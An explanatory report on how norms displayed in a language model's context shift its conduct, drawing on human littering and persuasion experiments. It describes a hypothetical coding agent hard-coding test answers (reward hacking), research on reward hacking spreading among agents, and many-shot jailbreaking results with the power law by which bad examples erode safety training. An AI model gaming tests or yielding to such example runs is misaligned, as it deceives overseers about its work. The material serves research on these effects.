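# How the norms displayed in a conversation shift a model's conduct

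## What counts as a norm displayed in a conversation?

People tend to do what they see others doing and what they believe others approve of. Social psychologists call what most others do in a situation a descriptive norm, and what most others approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to behave similarly. They adjust their conduct to worked examples, to earlier answers in the same conversation and to the work of other AI agents. Researchers can test whether the findings about people predict when a model will follow the conduct around it and when it will keep to its instructions.

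### What a model receives

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the end. The model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next output. That output depends on the context and on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training that stay fixed during ordinary use.

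Training has two broad stages. In the first and longer one, the model learns to predict text from books, websites and code. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant and to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction between a language model, which can continue any text, and OpenAI's own models, which the company has fine-tuned on conversations in which they play the assistant.

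A model can pick up new behaviour without further training. Suppose a user types three English sentences, each with its French translation beneath it, and then a fourth English sentence alone. A capable model translates the fourth sentence into French, though the user never asked for a translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context, with no change to the weights. Each pair of sentences is a demonstration, or shot.

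A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. People write user messages, the model produces assistant messages, and programs such as a web browser or a code runner return tool messages. The system prompt comes before all of these. It contains the developer's or operator's instructions and should take priority over everything after it.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that the service keeps no state. The model doesn't remember earlier turns, so the programmer's software ordinarily sends the full history again with every request. Programmers may include synthetic assistant turns that Claude never wrote, and OpenAI permits the same with its models. These turns have the same role label as genuine ones. In this report, "the record" means the earlier turns and actions in a context, whoever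 wrote them. The record may have gaps. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI's software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts.

Roles also determine whose instructions count. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks fixed root rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, the developer, the user, and finally weak defaults that it calls guidelines. Assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so under this ranking an assistant's earlier conduct in a conversation does not bind it. Nor should a model let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

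OpenAI does not want its models to disregard the conduct displayed in a conversation. Contextual cues can override guidelines in its Model Spec, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing without mentioning it. The 2026 revision adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies these changes on the grounds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. A model should therefore treat the conduct in its context as evidence of what people want, never as an order. This aim is reasonable but hard to meet when the evidence consists of eight examples of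 someone breaking a rule. OpenAI conceded in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### What is done and what is approved

The word "norm" can mean what people commonly do or what they think ought to be done. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls these descriptive and injunctive norms, and ties each to a different source of motivation. A descriptive norm motivates people because it is evidence about what works: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority saves the effort of working out the best action, and the result is usually good enough. An injunctive norm motivates people through the prospect of rewards or penalties that signal approval or disapproval, such as praise, exclusion or the rejection of a piece of work. People easily confuse the two norms because a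 group approves of most of what it does, but they conflict on a street where everyone drops litter and everyone disapproves of it. The paper adds that a norm directs behaviour mainly while a person's attention is on it, a condition it calls focus.

The norm that matters here is the one people perceive. Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues point out in *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter, that people judge their group from limited information and can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a set of interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. For a model, the counterpart of perception is whatever the context contains, so eight forged turns display the same conduct as eight genuine ones.

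Philosophers usually require more than common behaviour before they call something a norm. On Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform if they expect others to do so and believe that others think one ought to. Nearly everybody brushes their teeth in the morning, but this isn't a social norm on her account because nobody's brushing depends on whether others do it. A norm can also be in force when nobody is seen following it. Among the Ik, starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their catch, which makes sense only if a norm of sharing still existed.

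*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies this standard to groups of language-model agents and criticises most work on such groups for neglecting the difference between shared behaviour and shared expectations. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead emphasises sanctions, counting a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, general in scope, encourages it or discourages the alternative. By this definition, one user's thanks are a sanction but hardly a norm, since a single reply is no evidence that others would respond the same way.

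Few conversations could satisfy either definition, because a context can contain conduct and approval but cannot establish that the model holds expectations about them. The psychologists' less demanding terms fit better, as long as the norms are still described as "displayed". A context displays a descriptive norm when it shows or states how others commonly act, and an injunctive norm when it shows or states what they approve or disapprove of.

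### Where a norm can appear

Almost any part of a context can display one or the other. The examples in the table come from an imaginary programming job.

| Place in the conversation | Kind of norm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier turns | Descriptive, in an extended sense | Code that the agent wrote for previous tasks |
| Inserted turns and demonstrations | Descriptive | Three sample solutions that the developer put in the prompt |
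| Other agents' actions | Descriptive | A shared file of teammates' code |
| The user's manner | Descriptive | Curt, sloppy messages full of slang |
| A statement of how common something is | Descriptive | "Most agents on this project skip the comments" |
| Rules | Injunctive | A ban in the system prompt |
| Praise or acceptance | Injunctive | "Great, merged" |
| Rejection of work | Injunctive | A reviewer's refusal |
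| Exclusion | Injunctive | Teammates drop an agent from the group |

A descriptive norm is defined by what *others* do, so a model's own earlier turns don't strictly fit the definition. When a person follows their own past behavior, psychologists would more naturally call it habit or consistency. The term can be stretched to cover the model's earlier turns because they show how the assistant in this conversation behaves, and because someone else may have written them.

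A prompt can describe other people's conduct instead of showing it. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) introduces descriptive norms in the prompt as contextual information about how people behave, with no expectation that agents will mechanically reproduce the stated proportions. The peers don't have to exist, either. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), the peer group is only a few lines in the user's message: a statement that the model asked a certain number of other people before a vote, and a list of their replies.

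Many real passages display both norms. A developer who puts three sample solutions into a prompt shows how the work is usually done and, by choosing them, hints at approval. Silence is similarly ambiguous. If a user has watched an agent take the same shortcut eight times without complaining, a human newcomer would probably infer that the user tolerates it. To separate the two norms, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other constant.

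### The ninth task

A coding agent is a model with tools for reading files and writing and running code. Suppose an agent receives small programming tasks, each with a test that it can read. One task might be to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number, with a test that checks whether it returns 29 for the tenth. An honest solution would compute primes, but the agent could instead hard-code the answer by writing a function that always returns 29. That function would pass the test but be wrong for every other input. Hard-coding the answer is a simple form of reward hacking, which means passing a test or earning a score by a trick that does not do the intended work.

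The agent receives its ninth task. In the record, all eight earlier tasks ended with hard-coded answers and passed, although the system prompt forbids hard-coding.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built experiments around the same conflict but made one test in each problem faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent had to submit the failing code or report the fault. Agents in a team could open a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid interprets a teammate's cheat as showing agents what others did, and its acceptance as showing what the system approved. In the ninth task, the test was sound, so honest code would pass and the agent did not need to cheat.

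As it stands, the case sets a descriptive norm against an injunctive one. All eight tasks in the record show hard-coding, while the rule in the system prompt expresses disapproval of it. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the rule clearly prevails, because the system prompt has authority that the record lacks. Psychologically, the conflict is less clear-cut. The eight passes are also a faint sign of approval, though nobody authorised the test runner to approve anything, so the injunctive signals slightly contradict each other.

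If the rule is removed and the record is left unchanged, only the injunctive norm changes. The stated disapproval is gone, but the conduct on display is the same. The agent may still have a disposition against cheating, but that would come from post-training and be stored in the weights. It resembles what Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues call an internalized norm, an expectation that a person has absorbed so fully that it works without outside pressure. A model that refuses to cheat in this version is therefore not following a norm displayed in the conversation.

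Restoring the rule and marking each of the eight tricks "rejected" leaves the descriptive norm unchanged, because the code is identical and the agent still hard-coded eight times out of eight. The injunctive norm grows stronger, because the sanctions now agree with the rule. But a rejection is both an expression of disapproval and evidence that the trick failed. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, in which people conform to win or keep approval, from informational influence, in which they treat other people's conduct as evidence about the world. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* applies this distinction to models. If an agent stops hard-coding after eight rejections, it might be responding to either the disapproval or the evidence of failure, which makes the result harder to interpret.

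The last variation keeps the rule and the code the same but attributes the eight tricks to another agent. This changes whose conduct supplies the descriptive norm. It fits the psychologist's definition better, because the record now describes someone else's behavior. But the definition refers to "most others", and eight tasks from a single colleague show that colleague's habits and little about the team's. Eight agents with one trick each would come closer to the definition.

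### Predicting conduct without assuming a motive

Each version tests whether findings about people predict what the agent does on the ninth task. Cialdini and colleagues attribute copying the majority to people's desire to act effectively, and heeding approval to the sanctions that come with it. The predictions can apply to models even if this explanation doesn't. Rejection in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and the agent doesn't have to face colleagues after the session ends. If it still responds to rejection much as a person would, the prediction is right, but the reason is still unknown.

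Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. It means predicting a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. A chess player, for example, anticipates a program's next move by supposing that it wants to save its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy that requires no assumptions about what the system really is. Fluent, purposeful behaviour is not evidence of real intentions, and a claim that a system has them would need separate support.

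Researchers do slide from describing a model's behavior to attributing mental states to it. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) observes that they say a model "hallucinates" or is "confused", often without noticing the metaphor, though it grants that comparisons with people aid intuition and let the field draw on psychology. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many studies of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, use overtly mental language that their findings do not justify. One team asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation and used the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to answer. It would be a similar mistake to write that the agent in the ninth task wanted to fit in, when the only observation was a ninth hard-coded answer.

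Some philosophers would allow the stronger language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents have both. It makes an exception for psychofunctionalism, on which systems whose internal make-up differs so much from that of humans may lack mental states. But even if language agents have beliefs and desires, it doesn't follow that they have social motives. An agent could believe that the test requires the answer 29 and desire to pass it without caring about anyone's approval.

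The predictions can be wrong whatever the truth about motives. Suppose that agents hard-coded the ninth answer just as often when the eight tricks were marked "rejected" as when they were unmarked. The injunctive half of the comparison with people would then be wrong for that case. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because a system that merely continues patterns in text would also follow eight tricks with a ninth. Results therefore support the psychology of norms only where it predicts something that the simpler explanation does not.

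## What did experiments on people find about visible norms?

People who follow the crowd for a good reason behave the same way as people who merely imitate it, so researchers usually cannot tell the two apart by observing conformity. Cialdini and colleagues designed some of their five 1990 experiments to distinguish them. All five concerned littering. Almost everyone disapproves of littering, so the researchers knew the injunctive norm in advance, and they could set the descriptive norm by cleaning a place or filling it with rubbish.

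Focus theory implies that a shift of attention can change conduct even when both norms stay the same. A driver in a filthy car park should become more likely to litter when something draws her attention to the rubbish, and less likely when something reminds her that other people disapprove of littering.

### Litter and attention

In the first experiment, 139 drivers walked back to their cars through a hospital parking garage. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with handbills, wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. Each driver met an accomplice, who either walked past or dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew the driver's eye to the floor. An identical handbill was under the driver's windscreen wiper. There were no bins, and a hidden observer noted whether the driver threw the handbill on the ground.

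In the littered garage, 32% of drivers littered after the accomplice walked past and 54% after the accomplice dropped a handbill. In the clean garage, the figures were 14% and 6%. According to focus theory, littering fell in the clean garage because the dropped handbill drew attention to a floor on which almost nobody had littered. Imitation could explain the rise in the littered garage but not this fall, since seeing someone litter should have encouraged more littering. The idea that people spare clean places because litter does more damage there also fails to explain the fall, since the accomplice had already spoiled the floor and littering should therefore have risen.

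The fall to 6% is based on very few people. Two of 31 drivers littered, compared with seven of the 50 who saw no littering, and chance could easily produce such a gap. The rise in the littered garage was not statistically significant by itself either. There is firmer evidence that the state of the floor mattered much more when the accomplice had drawn attention to it.

The next two experiments used a single piece of litter, rather than an accomplice who littered, to attract attention. At an amusement park, 358 visitors each received a handbill and then turned a corner onto a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills were lying. With none on the ground, 18% littered. With one, 10% did, and with eight or sixteen, about 40% did. Cialdini and colleagues had predicted that littering would dip at one handbill and then rise, but the dip was again not statistically significant. They then used a more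 conspicuous object, the hollowed-out end of a watermelon, in a women's dormitory where 484 residents found fliers in their mailboxes. On a clean floor 10.7% of the women littered, and on a floor strewn with rubbish 26.7% did. When the watermelon rind was the only litter, 3.6% did, a significant drop.

The idea for the fourth experiment came from a gusty day during the first, when wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it. Almost nobody littered that day, even after the accomplice dropped a handbill. The researchers then swept the litter into three piles for some of 127 visitors and left it scattered for the others. The piles made little difference when the accomplice only walked by (29% littered, against 33% amid scattered litter). When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 18% littered near the piles and 45% amid the scattered litter. The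 garage held plenty of litter in both cases, so visitors saw much the same evidence of what people did there, but the piles also suggested that somebody disapproved of littering.

People might have avoided littering simply because they disliked the accomplice for doing it, so the fifth experiment used no accomplice. Each of 259 library visitors found a handbill on their windscreen with one of five messages. Of those whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it. The rate was 15% for a message about recycling, 18% for one about turning off lights, 22% for one about voting and 25% for one that recommended an art museum. Students had already rated how closely the other norms resemble the norm against littering, and visitors littered less when their handbill's norm was rated as closer. Cialdini and colleagues explain this by priming, in which one idea makes related ideas come to mind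 more readily.

None of these experiments measured attention. The researchers inferred it from what people did, and they concede that a lone piece of litter may have reminded people of society's disapproval rather than of what most visitors had done. A later paper that reused the title *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reported three experiments with 552 adults. These varied focus in more ways, using physiological arousal, another person's example, and procedures that turned people's attention on themselves. People obeyed the norm against littering only when one of these had brought it into focus. Their own commitment to the norm also made a difference only then, which is a strong claim because it implies that a sincerely held standard can have no effect on what people do when they aren't focused on it.

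### Carrying a norm to another place

Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, had an accomplice pick up somebody else's litter to show disapproval without words. The first of their three experiments involved 173 library visitors on their way to a clean or littered parking lot. The accomplice dropped a fast-food bag, picked one up or walked past. The table shows the percentage of people who then littered, both here and in the hospital garage.

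| Setting | Accomplice walks past | Accomplice drops litter | Accomplice picks litter up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital garage, clean | 14% | 6% | not tested |
| Hospital garage, littered | 32% | 54% | not tested |
| Hospital garage, later experiment, scattered litter | 33% | 45% | not tested |
| Hospital garage, later experiment, swept litter | 29% | 18% | not tested |
| Library parking lot, clean | 37% | 11% | 7% |
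| Library parking lot, littered | 38% | 30% | 4% |

After the accomplice picked up the bag, hardly anyone littered, whatever the state of the ground. When the accomplice only walked past, the state of the ground made no difference at the library (37% and 38% littered), as we would expect if norms have no effect when people aren't paying attention to them. It did make a difference in the garage, so people sometimes notice a norm without being prompted.

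In the littered parking lot, a dropped bag did not increase littering, which went against the earlier work. Reno and colleagues suggest that drivers could learn little from the bag about what to do with a handbill, whereas in the garage the accomplice had dropped the same handbill that the drivers later found. They offered this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, an example influences people much less when their own choice differs even slightly from it.

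The other two experiments tested whether a norm still affects people after they leave the place where they encountered it. Some visitors met the accomplice in the parking lot, and others on a grassy path separated from it by a brick wall. In the second experiment, with 137 people, 6.7% littered after seeing the accomplice pick up a bag and 22% after seeing the accomplice walk past. The location of the encounter made no detectable difference. The third experiment added a condition in which the accomplice put their own bag into a nearly full bin. When the encounter took place in the parking lot, 17% littered after seeing this, compared with 13% after the pick-up and 32% after the walk-by. When it took place on the path, the rates were 36%, 0% and 33%, respectively.

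The disapproval had an effect beyond the wall, but the good example did not. Reno and colleagues reason that a descriptive norm gives information about one place, while an injunctive norm concerns what the whole culture accepts. They also think the prospect of sanctions played a part, because someone who picks up a stranger's rubbish is reproaching other people, including onlookers, whereas someone who uses a bin only reveals a standard for their own conduct. A questionnaire supports the distinction: 91% of 70 students associated the pick-up mainly with what people approve of, and 87% associated the use of the bin mainly with what people do. The evidence for transfer is weak, however, because only 40 people in the third experiment met the accomplice on the path. In the parking lot, the combined effect of the two acts fell just short of statistical significance.

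### Written messages

Prompts display norms largely in words, so experiments with signs and notices come closer to a model's situation. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) describe an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park. Visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, and the park had put up signs giving the yearly loss as 14 tons. The researchers suspected that these signs made stealing seem normal. Over five weekends, they put out 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths and counted how many were missing after two hours.

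Each path had one of four signs at its entrance. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces of wood where the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and 5.00% where it said that the vast majority had left the wood alone. They took 5.33% where the sign asked them to leave the wood in the park, and 1.67% where it asked them not to remove it. The researchers expected negative wording to focus visitors more on whichever norm the sign contained, because people tend to give such wording more attention. They thought this explained why the two negatively worded signs had the highest and lowest theft rates.

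The experiment's design cannot establish that advertising bad behaviour increases it, although the experiment is often cited as proof. Every path had a sign, so nobody knows how much wood visitors would have taken without one. The two descriptive signs did not differ significantly. The analysis also treats each piece of wood as a separate case, although a single thief could have taken several. The evidence for the request not to remove wood is stronger, with 5 of 300 pieces taken.

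A true statement about the average can also reach people who already behave better than average. A 2002 Harvard survey of 746 American colleges found that nearly half were running campaigns meant to show students that their peers drank less than they thought. Some campaigns seem to have increased drinking. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, suspected that light drinkers were treating the average as a target, and tested the idea on household electricity use.

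Researchers hung notices on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each notice gave the household's recent energy consumption, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. Half of the households, chosen at random, also received a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less than the average and frowned if they had used more. Among households that received no face, those above the average (heavy users) cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, and those below it (light users) increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38 to 11.27. Light users who received a smile increased their consumption by only 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Heavy users who received a frown cut theirs by 1.72. The statistically significant changes were between 6% and 9% of the households' earlier consumption. Three weeks after a second notice, light users who had received no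 smile were still consuming more than they had at the start.

Chance may account for part of this movement towards the middle. A family that uses unusually little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because it was away for a weekend, will tend to use more in the next, regardless of any message it receives. Every group was given the neighbourhood average, so the experiment cannot measure this drift directly. The low-use households that also received a smiling face offer a partial check, because their consumption should have drifted upwards too, yet it barely rose. But Schultz and colleagues compared each group only with its own baseline and did not test whether the rise differed between the low-use households with and without the smiling face.

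### Conflicts between conduct and approval

In the library parking lot, visible disapproval had a much stronger effect than a littered floor, but an experiment with money had a different outcome. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They shifted players' expectations about what other dictators chose, and about what other dictators thought right, towards either selfishness or fairness. When the two expectations conflicted, players followed what they expected others to do, and their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect.

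This result does not refute focus theory, which predicts that people follow whichever norm is in focus, and the researchers had supplied both norms in the dictator game. But unless focus is measured independently of the outcome, the theory could explain any result by assuming that the norm people followed was the salient one. The emphasis on sanctions in Reno and colleagues suggests a better explanation. A stranger who picks up rubbish might well reproach the next person who drops some, but being told what others think is fair carries no such threat.

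Written prohibitions also have mixed effects. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people in a littered place littered more when there was a notice against littering than when there was only the litter. In a study of retirement saving, by contrast, people said they would save more after hearing that an expert advised it than after hearing that most employees did it. Approval seems to have more influence when it comes from someone with standing, though what people say about saving is weak evidence of what they will do.

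Deutchman and colleagues tested whether the two norms are as separate as focus theory requires. In six studies with 2,671 participants, they described various behaviours and asked how far other people approved of each one, how moral it was and whether the participant would do it. They then told participants that either 20% or 80% of people behaved that way and asked again. Participants who heard that a behaviour was common thought that others approved of it more, judged it more moral and were more inclined to do it. Hearing that it was rare had a smaller, opposite effect.

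Learning that a behavior was common shifted participants' beliefs more when it concerned fairness or convention than when it was harmful or a matter of personal preference. Participants also revised their views of what is moral for others more readily than for themselves. The studies were online surveys that recorded intentions, so they cannot show that anyone's conduct would change. Still, they complicate every experiment meant to vary only a descriptive norm, including those that put examples in a model's prompt.

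### Replications and the size of the effects

*Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) repeated parts of the work by Cialdini and colleagues and again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones. But a single piece of litter, which had seemed to reduce littering in the original work, increased it in the replication. This removes much of the support for the claim that one conspicuous violation strengthens a rule, since only the dormitory experiment had found a clearly significant drop in littering.

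In *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3* (2022), the same team then proposed an online test of the explanation for the original dip. They would show people photographs of clean and littered places and ask how strongly each one brought five norms to mind. Dear-Ferguson (2025) studied a similar question with videos in a doctoral dissertation. Participants found litter more salient when a scene contained one piece than when it contained none, and they expected more disapproval for littering there than in a fully littered scene. So a single piece of litter may well direct attention as the theory requires, even if it doesn't reliably reduce littering. A sign against littering had no effect on how salient the norm was or how strong people thought it was. In the first of the three studies, participants also didn't name other people's conduct as a reason for their own intentions, so asking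 people why they acted is a poor way to detect a norm's influence.

Estimates of a dirty setting's effect on littering vary widely. In a messy common room, more than half of a group of academics littered, compared with 18% in a clean one. Rommel reports a much smaller effect around benches on a university campus. The researchers either cleared the ground or left 25 cigarette butts on it, and over the next two hours the cleared ground gained only about half a butt less than the littered ground. Visitors to a picnic area even dropped less litter when it was already littered. A difference of 20 or 30 percentage points, as in the hospital garage, is therefore near the top of the range.

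The best-known claim about whose conduct people follow comes from experiments on towel reuse in hotels. Researchers in the United States reported that cards about other guests' habits increased towel reuse by more than 28%, and that the cards worked best when they described guests who had stayed in the same room. Later trials in two German hotels found such cards no more effective than an ordinary appeal to protect the environment, and describing guests from the same room did not consistently work better. Many of the German guests were already reusing their towels, which left less scope for an increase. The idea that people copy those in their own position is plausible, but these experiments support it only weakly.

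Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 572 articles on environmental behaviour from 56 countries. Descriptive and injunctive norms predicted behaviour about equally well, and norms that people had internalised predicted it better than either. Another meta-analysis, of 297 studies of consumers, linked descriptive norms to what people did and injunctive norms to what they intended to do. Neither result suggests that injunctive norms are generally stronger than descriptive ones. The first also gives a reason to expect that a disposition from training will often affect a model's conduct more than anything displayed in its context.

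### Six predictions for models

For models, "attention" has to mean something an experimenter can vary, such as where a rule appears in the context or whether a reminder comes before the model's next action. With that definition, the findings on people lead to six predictions, some much better supported than others.

1. Conduct shown more often is followed more, though one violation in a clean setting may strengthen the rule. A model should cheat more after eight examples of cheating than after two. Plain copying predicts this as well. The lone violation is a sharper test, because copying predicts slightly more cheating after one bad example among many good ones, and focus theory predicts less. Given the failed replication, a negative result here would say little about whether models resemble people.

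2. Only a norm in focus acts. A rule at the start of a long context should lose influence as other material accumulates, and regain it when someone repeats the rule just before the model acts. The same should hold for examples: an instruction that directs the model's attention to them should increase their effect, even if it doesn't ask the model to imitate them.

3. Salient disapproval offsets shown conduct. If a record of violations also shows somebody objecting to them, the model should violate the rule less than it would after the same record without the objections. A specific reproach should work better than a general prohibition, given how poorly signs against littering have performed. For the coding agent with eight hard-coded answers behind it, a "rejected" label on each should therefore do more than the ban in its system prompt.

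4. Approval carries over to new settings better than shown conduct does. Suppose a model sees shortcuts in programming tasks, or sees a reviewer condemn them, and then has to summarise a legal document. The condemnation should still reduce shortcuts in the summary, while the examples should have lost most of their effect. This prediction rests on small samples, but a system that only continued patterns would have no obvious reason to show the difference.

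5. It matters who displays the norm. The same conduct should influence a model more when it comes from several agents doing the model's own job than when it comes from one agent or from agents with a different role. Approval should count for more from someone with authority over the work. If the source made no difference to a model, the comparison with people would suffer only a little, because the human evidence on this point is itself in dispute.

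6. Those who behave better than the norm are pulled down to it. Suppose that one model cheats on 5% of tasks when left alone and another on 40%, and that both read that 20% of agents cheat. The first should begin to cheat more and the second less. Adding praise for honest work should prevent the first model's decline without undoing the second model's improvement.

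## How does the number of examples change what a model does?

The first prediction is that models will follow conduct more closely the more often it appears in their context, except that a single violation might strengthen the rule it breaks. There is plenty of evidence on the effect of repeated examples, because developers worry that a long run of bad ones can undo a model's safety training. There is less evidence on whether a single violation strengthens the rule.

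### Long runs of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports experiments in which a model's context held up to 256 demonstrations of an assistant behaving badly. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something that its post-training taught it to refuse. The experiments had only recently become possible, because the longest contexts grew during 2023 from the length of an essay to that of several novels. The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All are now obsolete, so the results are useful for showing how the effect changes with the number of demonstrations, but they reveal little about how safe current systems are.

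Five demonstrations had no visible effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens of context. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough for every model to adopt the answers it had been shown.

Percentages hide small changes. If a model's chance of misbehaving rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will probably still find nothing. Anil and colleagues therefore looked at the probability that the model assigned to a harmful response and took its negative logarithm, a number that shrinks towards zero as the response becomes certain. On average, it followed a power law:

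−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from demonstrations, and K is the floor on the negative logarithm. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 16, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Each fourfold increase in demonstrations then halves the negative logarithm. The probability of a harmful response is 0.0003 after 4 demonstrations, 0.02 after 16, 0.14 after 64 and 0.37 after 256. A tester would see the model start to fail after dozens of demonstrations, although the negative logarithm had been falling steadily from the first few.

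The same law also held for harmless tasks, including logic problems, trivia and common-sense questions. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models often had a higher α, so they needed fewer demonstrations. Anil and colleagues took the shared law as some evidence that harmful and harmless tasks depend on the same mechanism. If they do, it would be hard to block the harmful tasks without damaging performance on the harmless ones.

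The psychology of norms correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but so does every rival explanation. Models learn along the same kind of curve from a run of correct trivia answers, which displays nobody's norm. One finding hints that more than repetition is involved. Bad answers spread to a different topic when the examples covered many topics, but not when they covered only one. A human reader would probably draw the same distinction, since varied misconduct is better evidence of an assistant's general character.

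### Examples as evidence about character

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) express that idea as an equation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it were estimating which character it should play, with each example in the context as evidence. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to predict how the model's behaviour changes as examples accumulate.

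Take two possibilities: the assistant has the character that the examples display, or it does not. Before any examples, the odds of the displayed character are the prior odds. For a character that post-training has suppressed they are very low, perhaps one to several hundred. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a ratio, which is how probable the examples would be if the assistant had the character, divided by how probable they would be if it did not. The result is the posterior odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

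log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

If every example fits the character equally well, an ideal reasoner would add the same amount of evidence for each one, and the last term would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Real models learn more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount the evidence by a factor of N^(−α), which they take from the power law that earlier work had observed. Evidence then grows as N^(1−α), and the equation becomes:

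log posterior odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

The number b is the log prior odds, and γ is the gain, which sets how much the examples count. The model gives the answer that fits the character with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log posterior odds. This function is called a sigmoid because its graph is S-shaped. It stays near zero while L is strongly negative, passes 0.5 when L is zero, and levels off near one as L increases.

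For example, if the gain is 1 and α is 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples. We can then compare a prior of −6 with a prior of −9. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real model.

| Number of examples | Probability with a prior of −6 | Probability with a prior of −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
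| 64 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 81 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

With no examples, the model with the lower prior is about 20 times less likely to misbehave, so it would look much improved on an ordinary safety test. But lowering the prior only delays the change in behavior, moving the halfway point from 36 examples to 81. With a prior of −6, the coding agent with eight hard-coded answers in its record would have a 4% chance of hard-coding the next one, about 16 times the chance with an empty record.

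### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each built around one character. The characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each question, the model judged whether a statement was something it would say. The answer that fitted the character was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that merely learned to agree would not score well. The team included between 0 and 128 examples in the context, all consistent with the character, and drew 100 random sequences for each setting.

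The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the team repeated the work on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They also varied the prior directly by activation steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering towards a character should act like a higher prior and shift the S-curve left, so that fewer examples are needed, and it did so in all three models. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five characters. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the displayed character would take over, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen.

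These figures are impressive, but they come from an easier test than it may seem. The equation was fitted to data from some steering strengths and tested on others, so the fitting data already showed how behaviour changed with the number of examples. A harder test would fit the curve to the first ten examples and predict the next hundred. The equation also describes averages over many sequences, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these better than the raw data. The discount α is an empirical correction, since Bayes' rule gives no reason for the fiftieth consistent example to count for less than the fifth.

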